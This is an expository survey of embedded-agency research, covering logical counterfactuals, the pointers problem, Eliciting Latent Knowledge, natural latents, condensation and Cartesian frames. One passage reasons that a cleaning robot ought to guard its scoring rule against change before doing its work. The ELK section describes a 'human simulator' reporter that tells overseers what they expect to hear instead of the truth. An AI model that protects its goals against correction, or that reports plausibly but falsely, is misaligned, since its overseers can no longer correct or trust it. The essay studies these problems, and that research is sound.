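The agent needs a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would happen if something logically impossible were true. An agent can imagine the sun going out without contradicting logic, but if it knows its own code, "A returns 10" may be false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 3". Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already named logical counterfactuals as a promising research direction, after arguing that two standard formulations of decision theory could not describe an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate.

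The problem remains even if an agent is never completely certain what it will do. Suppose Emmy thinks there is one chance in a million that she will take the ten, because a cosmic ray might damage her circuits. She no longer has to divide by zero. But if the damage would also cost her $20, she expects to end up $10 worse off whenever she takes the ten, so she takes the five, which keeps the ten as improbable as before. She is right about what usually accompanies taking the ten, but she can't reliably infer from that what would happen if she decided to take it.

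She could force herself to try each bill occasionally, at moments she can't predict. If she faces the same choice often enough, she will learn what the ten is worth. Demski and Garrabrant think this works in many cases, but it can mislead her when others can predict her. In their example, she applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. She might go unpunished for stealing once at random, because nobody could foresee it, but she wouldn't get the job if she stole routinely. Random trials would therefore mislead her about the consequences of stealing routinely.

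A reader suggested giving every action an infinitely small probability, which would avoid the 0/0 without any actual experiments. Garrabrant replied that this implicitly brings back a boundary between the agent and its environment, because it assumes that the rest of the world ignores the agent's private randomness. He added a twin who runs the same code, with both getting nothing if their choices differ. Let p be the probability of taking the ten. An agent that proves that the twins always act alike expects 5 + 5p dollars, which favours taking the ten. But Löb's theorem may also let it prove that its twin takes the five, and it then expects 5 − 5p, which favours taking the five. The reader answered that the twins' random bits might differ, so neither claim would be exactly provable.

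Under the *chicken rule*, a more direct remedy, an agent that proves it will take a certain action takes a different one. If its proofs are reliable, it can never prove in advance which bill it will take, and Garrabrant says that with enough time it will prove the correct value of each. But this works only if the agent draws every conclusion that follows from what it has proved. A less thorough prover might miss "I take the five" and still prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2", which could be enough to restart the loop. Demski also mentions an agent that acts on whichever proof has the highest payoff, but says it does badly in another puzzle, Troll Bridge.

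One alternative is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two that avoid this while remaining defensible as models of human-like belief. An agent that couldn't use Löb's theorem couldn't complete step 5, but it would still need some way to tell what the ten was worth.

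People take the ten without difficulty. Demski suggests that if you know you'll take the ten and also think about yourself, you may make an absurd prediction about the alternative, such as that you'd have to be blind to take the five. This does no harm, because you take the ten anyway. One reader said that when he imagines choosing the worse option, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he never would. Demski agreed, and said the remaining problem was to formalize this blindness so that it reliably gives good results. An agent that ignored its own code would take the ten, but only because its designer had already drawn a boundary between it and the rest of the world.

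Designers don't have this problem. They can insert a program that always returns 5, then one that always returns 10, and see that the second earns more. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this treats the universe as having a hole where the agent goes, and that making the hole is most of the work. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly distinguishes between problems seen from outside and problems an agent faces about itself, and notes that much theorizing about embedded agents can be done from outside. This seems right, and it means that someone choosing which agent to build can reasonably assume that the agent is separate from the world, although the agent, once built, can't assume this about itself.

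### Tomorrow's agent

The designer's formula has a single, unchanging U. On an embedded view, Emmy on Monday can influence what Emmy does on Tuesday only by affecting the physical system that will be there then. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that to such an agent, the future self "is just another part of the environment". They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same.

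Suppose the cleaning robot can either clean a cell now, which is worth 1, or use that time to protect the memory that stores its scoring rule. Without protection, there is a 10% chance that the rule changes overnight, and tomorrow's robot would then do work worth 20 less by today's rule. Protecting the rule is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than cleaning the cell, so the robot should do that first. It uses the same calculation to decide whether to keep its goal as it does to decide where to sweep. Over a month, "the robot's goal" is shorthand for the goals of thirty robots, one for each day, which match only if each robot helps preserve the rule.

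An agent's earlier and later selves can disagree about what to do even if they have the same goal. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it brings p down to 0, so she loses nothing. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if she always shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high. She will lose $1 half the time, an average of 50 cents. If she always hides her card, p stays at 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents. Alice therefore wants to hide every card before the draw, but wants to show her card once she has drawn a low one. Her goal hasn't changed, but she now has information that favours breaking her plan.

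Under *updateless decision theory*, Alice should do whatever her earlier self would have committed to. That self has to choose a response to everything that might happen. With two actions and ten possible observations, she has to compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans instead of two actions, and she knows less than the later Alice. She may also fail to foresee what actually happens, since embedded agents often think of new possibilities later.

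In standard Bayesian theory, Tuesday's agent stays consistent with Monday's, because learning only rules out possibilities that were there from the start. Emmy is too small to start with all of them, so she needs a way to trust her later self without predicting exactly what it will do, much as you can plan a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step. The known methods have two difficulties. If an agent trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning produces, it becomes inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. If it trusts its future self for no reason, it may put off a task forever, as the agent with the button could.

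This trust can also be misplaced. David Manheim, commenting on the post, described someone who has a five-page report due at 10 a.m. and is deciding at 10 p.m. when to sleep. The person knows that they reason worse at 1 a.m., so they decide now instead of waiting until then. They predict their own behavior as they might predict a tired colleague's, well enough to finish the report.

### A small agent with a true theory

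Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy can't model her world in every detail, because the model would have to include her whole self, and "an agent can't fit inside its own head". In 2020, adamShimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* repeated a version of this argument in which a perfect model would have to represent itself, then that representation, and so on forever. The researcher Vladimir Nesov objected in a comment that the argument would also rule out quines, which are real programs that print their own complete source code.

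Nesov's counterexample uses two programs, A and A′, that always behave the same way. The agent is A, and its code contains an exact description of the world, W(A′), in which A′ plays the agent's part. If A′ takes 50 lines and the rest of the world takes 150, the description takes 200 lines, and the agent's code might take 1,000, including those 200. There is no infinite regress, because A′ contains no description of the world. To see what its actions lead to, the agent would have to discover that it behaves like A′, but it needn't know this from the start. Nesov called the original passage sloppy, but accepted that it makes some sense in context because of the words "in every detail".

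The objection is correct about descriptions, since a part of the world can contain a true and complete theory of the whole, as long as the theory is short. But that part still can't keep a separate record of the current state of everything, for the same reason that nine bits weren't enough for the floor. Another participant in the discussion, John Wentworth, suggested that his world model contains a copy of itself, which he expands only as far as he needs. On this view, the interesting issue is which questions such a model can answer and how quickly.

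Demski and Garrabrant concede much of this. They write that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. They call uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs *logical uncertainty*. For example, an agent might know the exact rules and starting pattern of a grid of cells and still not know how many cells will be alive after a trillion steps, because there may be no faster way to find out than to run the grid. If its goal depends on that number, the agent knows exactly which world it is in without knowing how good that world is.

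Ordinary probability theory can't describe this situation, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent already believes. The agent also can't easily start with rough probabilities and correct them as it proves more. A result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. Demski and Garrabrant report that if an agent keeps updating on new proofs, its probabilities can swing back and forth without settling. Logical induction, the basis of Demski's account of preference, was an early attempt to deal with this kind of uncertainty.

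Logical uncertainty also lets Emmy be unsure which bill she will take, which postpones the 0/0 problem. But it doesn't ensure that she has sensible expectations about the bill she leaves behind, and she may still work out her choice before she acts.

### Whether anyone needs the theory

Few people would build a machine that searches for proofs about itself before picking up money, though Demski says that someone once seriously proposed a program like the one above. He and Garrabrant say they don't expect future AI systems to use such logic, or to fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals". They compare themselves to a computer scientist who studies a program too slow to run, in order to understand something that also matters for faster ones. They study the problem because they worry that if the basic concepts of agency fail when the agent is part of the world, people who use those concepts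 to design powerful systems won't understand what they are building.

This is a good reason to study idealized models, but it doesn't show that this particular model captures what matters in real systems. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point against AIXI, which they think leaves out problems that embedded agents have to solve. They also acknowledge that evolution produced human brains without any understanding of these problems, and they don't try to settle how much theory AI developers need. A machine that has picked up thousands of bills will probably value a ten correctly, so the puzzle seems most relevant to actions an agent has never tried and to situations where others can predict what it will do.

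*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* brings the theory somewhat closer to practice because its ideal agents, like the large pretrained models behind many current AI agents, predict their own actions as well as their observations. Its agents follow *evidential decision theory* rather than relying on logical counterfactuals. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most glad to learn it had taken. The rival *causal decision theory* treats the choice as an intervention from outside and considers only what it would cause. The paper acknowledges that judging what would have happened if an agent had acted differently requires assumptions, and it states them explicitly in its definition of an *embedded equilibrium*.

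The paper proves a weaker result about learning. If the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can apparently be wrong about actions the agent almost never takes. Suppose Emmy has taken the five every day for years, and believes that she would take the ten only if something had gone badly wrong with her. She will see nothing that changes her mind, like the robot that never left its corner. A prior that favours simple universes might have kept her from forming this belief, since it is simpler for both bills to be worth their face value.

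## Goals stated over things in the agent's own model (from 2019)

Emmy's goal was money, and the puzzle of the two bills depends on everyone knowing what money is. People's goals are more often about friends, trees or clean floors, which are things in their own models of the world. Someone who wants to help them has to find out what, if anything, those things correspond to in the world itself. The assumption of settled reference comes up again here, this time for agents that learned their models and can't look up what the terms stand for.

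Wentworth (2019) argues in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* that many difficulties in defining what people want come from people being embedded agents. Suppose an AI learns its operator's wishes from keyboard input. A cat walks across the keys, and the AI takes the result as an instruction. The programmers then add a filter to ignore cats, but it also discards some strange but important messages from the operator. A microphone would have similar faults. No channel carries all of the operator's output and nothing else, so making the AI uncertain about which channel does so doesn't help.

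It is just as hard to say what people's wishes are about. Nobody has preferences about quantum fields, but if the world consists of them, people's wishes must somehow be about how they are arranged. Some wishes also depend on things that never happen, as when a diner enjoys a meal less because he passed up another that was nearly as good.

One reader thought learned common sense would solve most of this problem. The reader argued that a system needs common sense to do useful work, and that common sense helps with prediction, so training should produce it. Wentworth doubted that the parts of common sense that help with prediction are the parts that matter here. A system can know that a cat produced the letters, but if its objective is to satisfy whatever the keyboard sends, knowing this gives it no reason to ignore them. He is right about such a system, but the reader was imagining one that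 already uses its common sense to interpret instructions. They disagree about how hard it is to build a system that does this.

### Values as a function of latent variables

A *latent variable* is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent infers from observations and never observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's moods are latent variables, since the eyes receive only light. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that what people value is mostly a function of their latent variables. He assumes an ordinary Bayesian agent with a clean Cartesian boundary, so the pointers problem doesn't depend on embeddedness.

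The agent wants these variables to actually have good values, not just to estimate that they do. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Wentworth also imagines paying to have your name engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that leaves the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque just before launch, you won't have got what you paid for, even though you won't know it.

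A utility function can depend on variables the agent never thinks about. Suppose it adds up the happiness of eight billion people, and a choice would raise one neighbour's happiness from 5 to 7. The choice adds 2 to the total, whatever the total is. The agent can therefore compare its options without scoring a complete world state. An observer also can't learn from the agent's behaviour how much it values people its choices don't affect.

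An AI that tries to learn these values from people's judgments may learn something else. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they rank it normally if mass killings happen there and don't appear in the pictures. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. If it asked people to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the results, which they often can't do.

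The *pointers problem* is to work out what an agent's latent variables correspond to in the environment or in another agent's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Some of these variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to *be* happy, so convincing the person that the ghosts are happy wouldn't count. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variable the person cares about.

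In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy called the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had already asked how to carry a utility function from one model to another. She thought Wentworth had left out that people are still learning. A person has many hypotheses about the world, and a goal has to make sense under each of them. She proposed a starting model that contains the things the goal mentions but leaves most of their behaviour unspecified. Every hypothesis must then include a map from its own states to those of the starting model. For the cleaning robot, the starting model might contain only clean and dirty cells, and a hypothesis about grains of dust would include a rule for how many grains make a cell dirty. The goal then has a value under every hypothesis. But two hypotheses can predict the same observations and still map their states differently, and Kosoy left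 open what an agent could be sure of learning in that case.

### Depression as a single thing

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, found that people were using the phrase for several problems at once.

| Problem | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't inspect a whole world, so an option can look good to them without being good. |
| Compressed pointers | Nobody can write out human values in full, so a small amount of information has to direct the system to them. |
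| Identifiability | The same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. |
| Ontology mismatch | The system's model may lack the things that people value. |
| Manipulation | A system that is still learning people's values may gain by changing them. |

Identifiability is a serious problem because the same behavior can fit opposite values. A person who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate it and choose badly. Demski cites Armstrong's result that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such reversals. But Demski thinks Wentworth's essay was mainly about ontology mismatch, which would remain even if we knew a person's values exactly.

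His example is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is only the symptoms, which reinforce one another. Suppose there are five symptoms, each present or absent. A table of all 32 combinations requires 31 probabilities. A model with a hidden yes-or-no variable needs one probability for depression and two for each symptom, or 11 in all. If this model fits the data about as well, it is much more convenient. But its user now believes in a further fact, whether the person is depressed, which could in principle differ while all five symptoms stayed the same.

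Statisticians had worried about this long before. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning about researchers who name a latent variable and then treat it as real. In his view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for correlations between test scores. This attitude may be healthy for a statistician, but it's awkward for somebody with a goal, since a person who wants a friend to recover is not hoping for a change in some correlations.

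Suppose an AI models the five symptoms and their links in detail and has no variable for depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that depression is gone, and it would help them less if it adopted their cruder model. Wentworth suggested looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that an AI shouldn't just use the least bad one. He proposes that the AI use models that, *according to the person's own beliefs*, track what the person cares about.

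This allows the AI to know more than the person does. If you think your own judgments of who is depressed are right 70% of the time and an eminent psychiatrist's are right 95% of the time, you would want the AI to judge as the psychiatrist does rather than always agree with you. Demski's proposal seems better than a direct translation, but it requires people to judge correctly whether an AI is tracking the truth or only telling them what they expect to hear.

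The proposal also leaves the person to decide what to do with their values when a belief behind them turns out to be false. In Demski's modified ghost example, someone values honesty, diligence and family loyalty as ways to please their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep those values without the explanation, drop them all, or try to work out which ones they would have had anyway. An AI could perhaps predict which they would do, but they might not trust their own first reaction and might want help thinking it through.

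### Two models with the same predictions

If an AI could predict everything a person will ever see, it might seem that its model must contain whatever the person's model is about. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Two cameras look at one cell of the floor, and each reports "clean" or "dirty". In Ann's model, the cell is clean with probability 0.5, and each camera independently reports its condition correctly 90% of the time. Both cameras report "clean" with probability

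0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

Both cameras also report "dirty" with probability 0.41, and each of the two mixed results has probability 0.09. Ben's model contains no dirt. The first camera's report is a fair coin toss, and the second camera repeats it 82% of the time. So both report "clean" with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, and the other three results also have the same probabilities as before.

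Ann's goal that the cell be clean has nothing to refer to in Ben's model, although no record of the two reports could be evidence for one model over the other. Covering the first camera would affect the second in Ben's model but not in Ann's. But Ben could add a separate rule for covered cameras, and for any other experiment Ann thought of, and still leave out the dirt. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) connects this kind of indeterminacy with the philosopher W. V. Quine's 1975 work on theories that make the same predictions but have quite different contents. Putnam argued for a similar conclusion in the same period by reinterpreting the words of one theory.

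### A diamond in a vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report presents a version of the problem for trained systems, using the example of a vault that holds a diamond. A *predictor* receives a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted video and decide whether to approve the plan. But a thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video would still look fine.

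To predict that video correctly, the predictor may need to represent the thief, the picture and the missing diamond. The proposal is to train a second program, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on scenes where they are sure of the answer.

The main counterexample is a reporter that learns to predict what a person would say after watching the video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call it the *human simulator*, and call the reporter they want the *direct translator*. If people label 10,000 training scenes correctly, both reporters get all 10,000 right. In the scene with the picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes", but this scene isn't in the training set because people would have labelled it wrongly. People could install more cameras and label harder scenes, but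 a human simulator would then learn to predict what people with more cameras conclude.

Training could favour simple or fast reporters. But if the predictor's model is very unlike a person's, translating it could be more complicated and slower than imitating a person. Demski had described the same problem for a system that learned from labelled scenes of bridge-building. The newer version makes it clearer that the missing knowledge may already be inside the machine, in a form that nobody can read.

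Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately use a demanding standard. They reject a training method if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it would produce the wrong reporter. So the counterexample shows that correct answers in training don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. Training might go wrong less often if the predictor's concepts were close to people's.

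### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* gives a reason to expect this. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. The exact positions of the molecules in a room have no traceable effect on the next room, but the temperature does. If short summaries like temperature contain nearly everything useful at a distance, people, aliens and machines should arrive at roughly the same summaries, because they all need to predict things without tracking every molecule. "Tree" may be such a summary, since examining one tree reveals a good deal about others. Lewis's natural properties had a similar purpose, but he judged naturalness by fundamental physics, whereas Wentworth uses a statistical standard.

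The hypothesis allows for exceptions. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview about his research plan, discusses unnatural abstractions in humans. Wentworth and Lorell's everyday evidence is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples. So few examples can't single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so the children must have ruled out most of them before they heard the word.

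Wentworth and Lorell make the idea precise for a world with at least two observable parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is a *natural latent* over these parts if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

Take 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Before any flips, you would expect 250 heads in the second half. If the first half has 300 heads, you should expect about 300 in the second, so the halves are not independent. But if you already knew that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, you would expect 300 heads in the second half whatever happened in the first. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly.

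A coin's bias satisfies redundancy only approximately. If 300 of the first 500 flips are heads, you can estimate the bias as 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.02. The second 500 flips will usually give nearly the same estimate, but neither half reveals the later decimal places. If you kept only whether the coin favours heads, each half would nearly always reveal the answer, but mediation would fail. Knowing only that the coin favours heads, you would expect 375 heads in the second half, and after seeing 300 in the first you would lower this to about 300. Rounding the bias more finely makes the halves closer to independent given the rounded value but makes that value harder to recover from one half, and no rounding satisfies both conditions exactly.

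### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob. It assumes that

1. they agree on how to divide some of what they observe into X₁ and X₂;
2. they assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂;
3. each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, so that it fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

Alice can then be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is a function of Bob's, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

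The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Alice's variable is natural but Bob's doesn't determine it. Then for some value of Bob's variable, Alice's could still be either "high" or "low". Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so there is some chance that X₁ indicates "high" while X₂ indicates "low". This is impossible because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, so they must always indicate the same value.

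For the other direction, Bob may choose an odd latent variable, such as a complete copy of X₁. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once you know X₁, seeing it again tells you nothing more about X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's, X₁ alone must determine hers. Bob could also have copied X₂, so X₂ alone must determine hers as well.

The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, where the redundant variable is whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches usually agree, and knowing the majority in one leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is close to one half. The proof then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits,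 of uncertainty about the majority, compared with a full bit without knowing the bias. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives an independent proof of the step this guarantee relies on.

The theorem explains what went wrong between Ann and Ben. Ben's latent variable was a copy of the first camera's report. One report is wrong 10% of the time, so the condition of the cell wasn't redundant and Ben's model could leave it out. Suppose instead that each camera takes 25 pictures, with independent errors. The majority of either camera's pictures is then wrong less than one time in a million. If Ben's latent variable is a list of the first camera's 25 reports, Ann can work out from it whether the cell is clean, even though Ben still doesn't mention dirt.

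Now suppose there is some chance that a photograph of a clean floor is hanging in front of both cameras. The two sets of pictures together show whether the scene in view looks clean, which can be a natural latent, but the condition of the floor behind the photograph is not one. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation of "looks clean to the cameras" but not of "is clean", so it doesn't by itself solve the problem of the vault. The observations would have to include other evidence, such as dust on the robot's brushes, and somebody would still have to know which natural latent the goal was about.

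### Whether valued things qualify

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes this as an attempt to get from agreement on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, to agreement on abstract concepts. That would be a real gain, but a depressed person and a better-informed doctor may already disagree about the readings. The theorem also doesn't cover the many things that an AI worth consulting would predict better than people do.

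The things people value may not be natural latents either. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant variable is the colour of a bicycle, which you can tell from almost any small patch of the bicycle in a photograph. You can't tell from a small patch whether a painting is beautiful, because its beauty depends on how the patches go together. Welfare may be an intermediate case. If someone is miserable, their sleep, their diary and their conversation might each show it, but plenty of miserable people seem cheerful at work. Diamond looks easier because any piece of the crystal reveals how its atoms are arranged. A diamond maximizer may therefore have been an unusually favourable example.

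These are guesses, and in principle one could check them. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to compute a candidate that comes within a known margin of the best natural latent. If the candidate is poor, no really good one exists. But the method needs a probability distribution over the observations, and nobody has one for everything that bears on a person's welfare. A reader who reviewed *Natural Latents*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, enjoyed the theory as a way of looking at things but had so far got little practical use from it.

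Experiments on trained networks show that some concepts recur. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in two early language models, BERT and ELMo, without naming the categories in advance. It found some that people would recognize, such as whether a name belongs to a person, and some distinctions outside the standard lists, such as between large and small numbers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which Wentworth and Lorell cite, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models by checking whether they represent the same items as similar. The match improved as the models became more capable, but it reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as high.

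Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would probably acquire many human categories even if those categories weren't natural. A machine that had learned physics or biology from instruments alone would be a fairer test. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that a learner can recover hidden concepts if the classes of examples it sees are diverse enough, and confirms this on artificial and real data. None of this work tests whether a network's version of a valued concept stays close to the human one when a system optimizes strongly for it.

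### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) offers a different account of why two agents might share concepts. Demski (2025), in a review also called *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose label mentions any of them. The only thing to minimize is the total length of the notebooks fetched.

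Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 60 pages, and both also require the same 40 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one topic | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One large notebook | 160 | 160 |
| Two notebooks, with the equations copied into each | 100 | 200 |
| Two notebooks, and a third for the equations | 100 | 160 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary compression would only reward keeping the whole library short, which might produce one unreadable block. Condensation rewards storing shared information separately, and the notebooks then serve as latent variables. For repeated flips of a coin, the notebook that every question needs contains the bias, and each flip has its own small notebook for whatever the bias doesn't determine.

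Eisenstat proved that if two such arrangements are both nearly as efficient as possible, their latent variables approximately correspond. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) paraphrases this as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data. The conditions are strict, though. *A Summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that in a perfect condensation, any single observation that a latent variable contributes to must be enough to reveal it. This works fairly well for data in tight clusters, because one point shows roughly where its cluster's centre is. The same paper shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation is more general because it covers many latent variables at several levels, but it only guarantees an approximate correspondence for each variable taken together with all the broader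 ones above it.

Demski prefers to think of the variables at the start of Eisenstat's theory as questions that interest the agent rather than as raw observations. This matters for goals because two agents with different questions may have no reason to organize the same world the same way. If a machine never has to answer a question that depends on whether people are lonely, its library may have no notebook about loneliness.

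In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat writes that he would like less artificial examples than his own, whose latent variables are the biases of dice and whose observations are each the sum of two rolls. He has some doubt that visual scenes will meet the stronger conditions he has studied. A model of a tree might have one variable for its position and others for its branches. One can't be sure of the tree's shape without looking at the branches, so information about the tree is hard to separate from information about a branch unless the tree is much larger than its branches.

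He hopes for weaker forms of agreement in such cases. His example is a random walk, in which a point moves up or down by one unit at each step. Two people could summarize the same walk by recording its position at different moments, so that none of the first person's records matched any of the second's. But a few of the second person's records would usually give a good estimate of any one of the first's. Similarly, several variables in a machine's detailed model of symptoms might together determine the single variable for depression that a person cares about.

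## Agents and goals without a fixed boundary (from 2020)

The theorems about shared concepts assume that two agents already agree on what their observations are, which presupposes a boundary between each agent and the rest of the world. An embedded agent isn't given such a boundary in advance. Since 2020, several researchers have tried to describe agents and their goals with a boundary that can move, or without one.

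### A grid of choices

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, draws the boundary between agent and environment in different places over one fixed set of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world to each pair of options. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents it as a matrix, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and worlds as entries. Each row is a way the agent can choose to be, so it can be a whole plan rather than a single movement.

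In one of Garrabrant's examples, a person either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or sunny, which makes four possible worlds. The numbers in brackets are invented scores for how much the person likes each world.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | carries it in the rain (5) | carries it in the sun (7) |
| **No umbrella** | gets wet (0) | walks freely in the sun (10) |

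If the chance of rain is 0.3, carrying the umbrella gives an expected score of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.4, and leaving it at home gives 0.7 × 10 = 7. We can redraw the boundary without changing the worlds or their scores.

| What counts as the agent | Rows | Columns | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | umbrella, none | rain, sun | none (7) |
| The person and a window to look through | umbrella, none, umbrella only in rain, umbrella only in sun | rain, sun | umbrella only in rain (8.5) |
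| The weather | rain, sun | umbrella, none | sun, whatever the person does |
| The person and the weather together | one for each of the four worlds | a single column | no umbrella in the sun (10) |

The mathematics allows even the weather to be treated as an agent. The utility function is the same in all four frames, so a goal about worlds doesn't have to specify where the agent ends. But the placement of that boundary determines what the agent can do about the goal.

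Garrabrant also defines observation without giving the agent any inputs. An agent can observe rain if, for any two of its options, it has a third that gives the same world as the first whenever it rains and the same world as the second whenever it doesn't. The person with the window passes this test, but the person without one fails because they have no option to carry the umbrella only when it rains. An agent *controls* an event if one of its options guarantees the event and another prevents it, so both people control whether they carry the umbrella.

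It follows that no agent can both observe and control the same event. Suppose the person could observe whether she will carry the umbrella. She would then have an option that matches "none" if she carries it and "umbrella" if she doesn't. Taking that option, she would carry it exactly when she doesn't, which is impossible. The chicken rule, which stops an agent from proving in advance what it will do, was an attempt to enforce the same separation in an agent that could read its own code, whereas in a frame the separation follows from the definitions.

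Whether an agent can observe something also depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose the worlds record whether the person looked out of the window. If she looks and then carries the umbrella only in rain, the resulting rainy world differs from the one where she carries it without looking, so by the definition she can't observe rain. If we drop that detail from the worlds, she can observe it.

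Somebody therefore still has to supply the worlds. A frame also treats choice as basic, so it describes agency from the agent's point of view and can't be applied directly to a system that follows deterministic laws. Herrmann had complained that Jeffrey's theory didn't identify which propositions an agent can make true. A frame identifies them precisely, but only after somebody has listed the agent's options as its rows.

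### Four kinds of goal

A goal defined over worlds still applies when the boundary between agent and environment moves, but some goals are defined in terms of that boundary. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) sorts goals by which part of the standard agent-environment model they apply to.

| The goal scores | Example | What the agent does if it can deceive its senses or alter its mind |
|---|---|---|
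| states of the environment | a robot that collects stamps | neither, unless it helps to get stamps |
| observations | a bot that wants a perfect virtual reality | builds the virtual reality, but usually leaves its mind alone |
| internal states | a bot that cares only about being happy | either, whichever makes it happier |
| actions | a bot that only wants to twitch | twitches |

People can combine these types. Someone who wants to reduce suffering in the world but won't lie to achieve it has a goal about both the environment and their own actions.

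The classification also casts some doubt on the idea of wireheading. Agents that score observations and agents that score internal states both count as wireheaders, although they behave differently. It is unclear whether the twitching bot is one too. An agent that only wants to be happy could find it just as odd that the stamp collector never puts a wire in its own head.

You usually can't tell which type an agent is by watching its behavior. Suppose Alice refuses to enter a virtual reality. She may care about the real world, or she may care only about her observations and hate seeing herself go in. The second goal fits everything she does, but it needs a special exception for each illusion she refuses. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* therefore suggests choosing the simplest description of the agent's behavior. This works for Alice but not for a thermostat, whose readings correspond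 one to one with its internal states, so a goal about either describes it equally simply.

Behaviour occasionally rules out a type of goal. If the whole environment is one switch and an agent flips it at every step, the agent can't be aiming for a preferred position, because it would stop flipping once the switch was there.

The type of goal also depends on where we draw the boundary between the robot and its environment. The cleaning robot's memory is in a corner of the nine-cell floor. If we count that corner as part of the robot, a goal about the nine bits is about the robot's internal state. If we count it as part of the floor, the same goal is about the environment. The robot is the same in both cases and will drive to the same corner.

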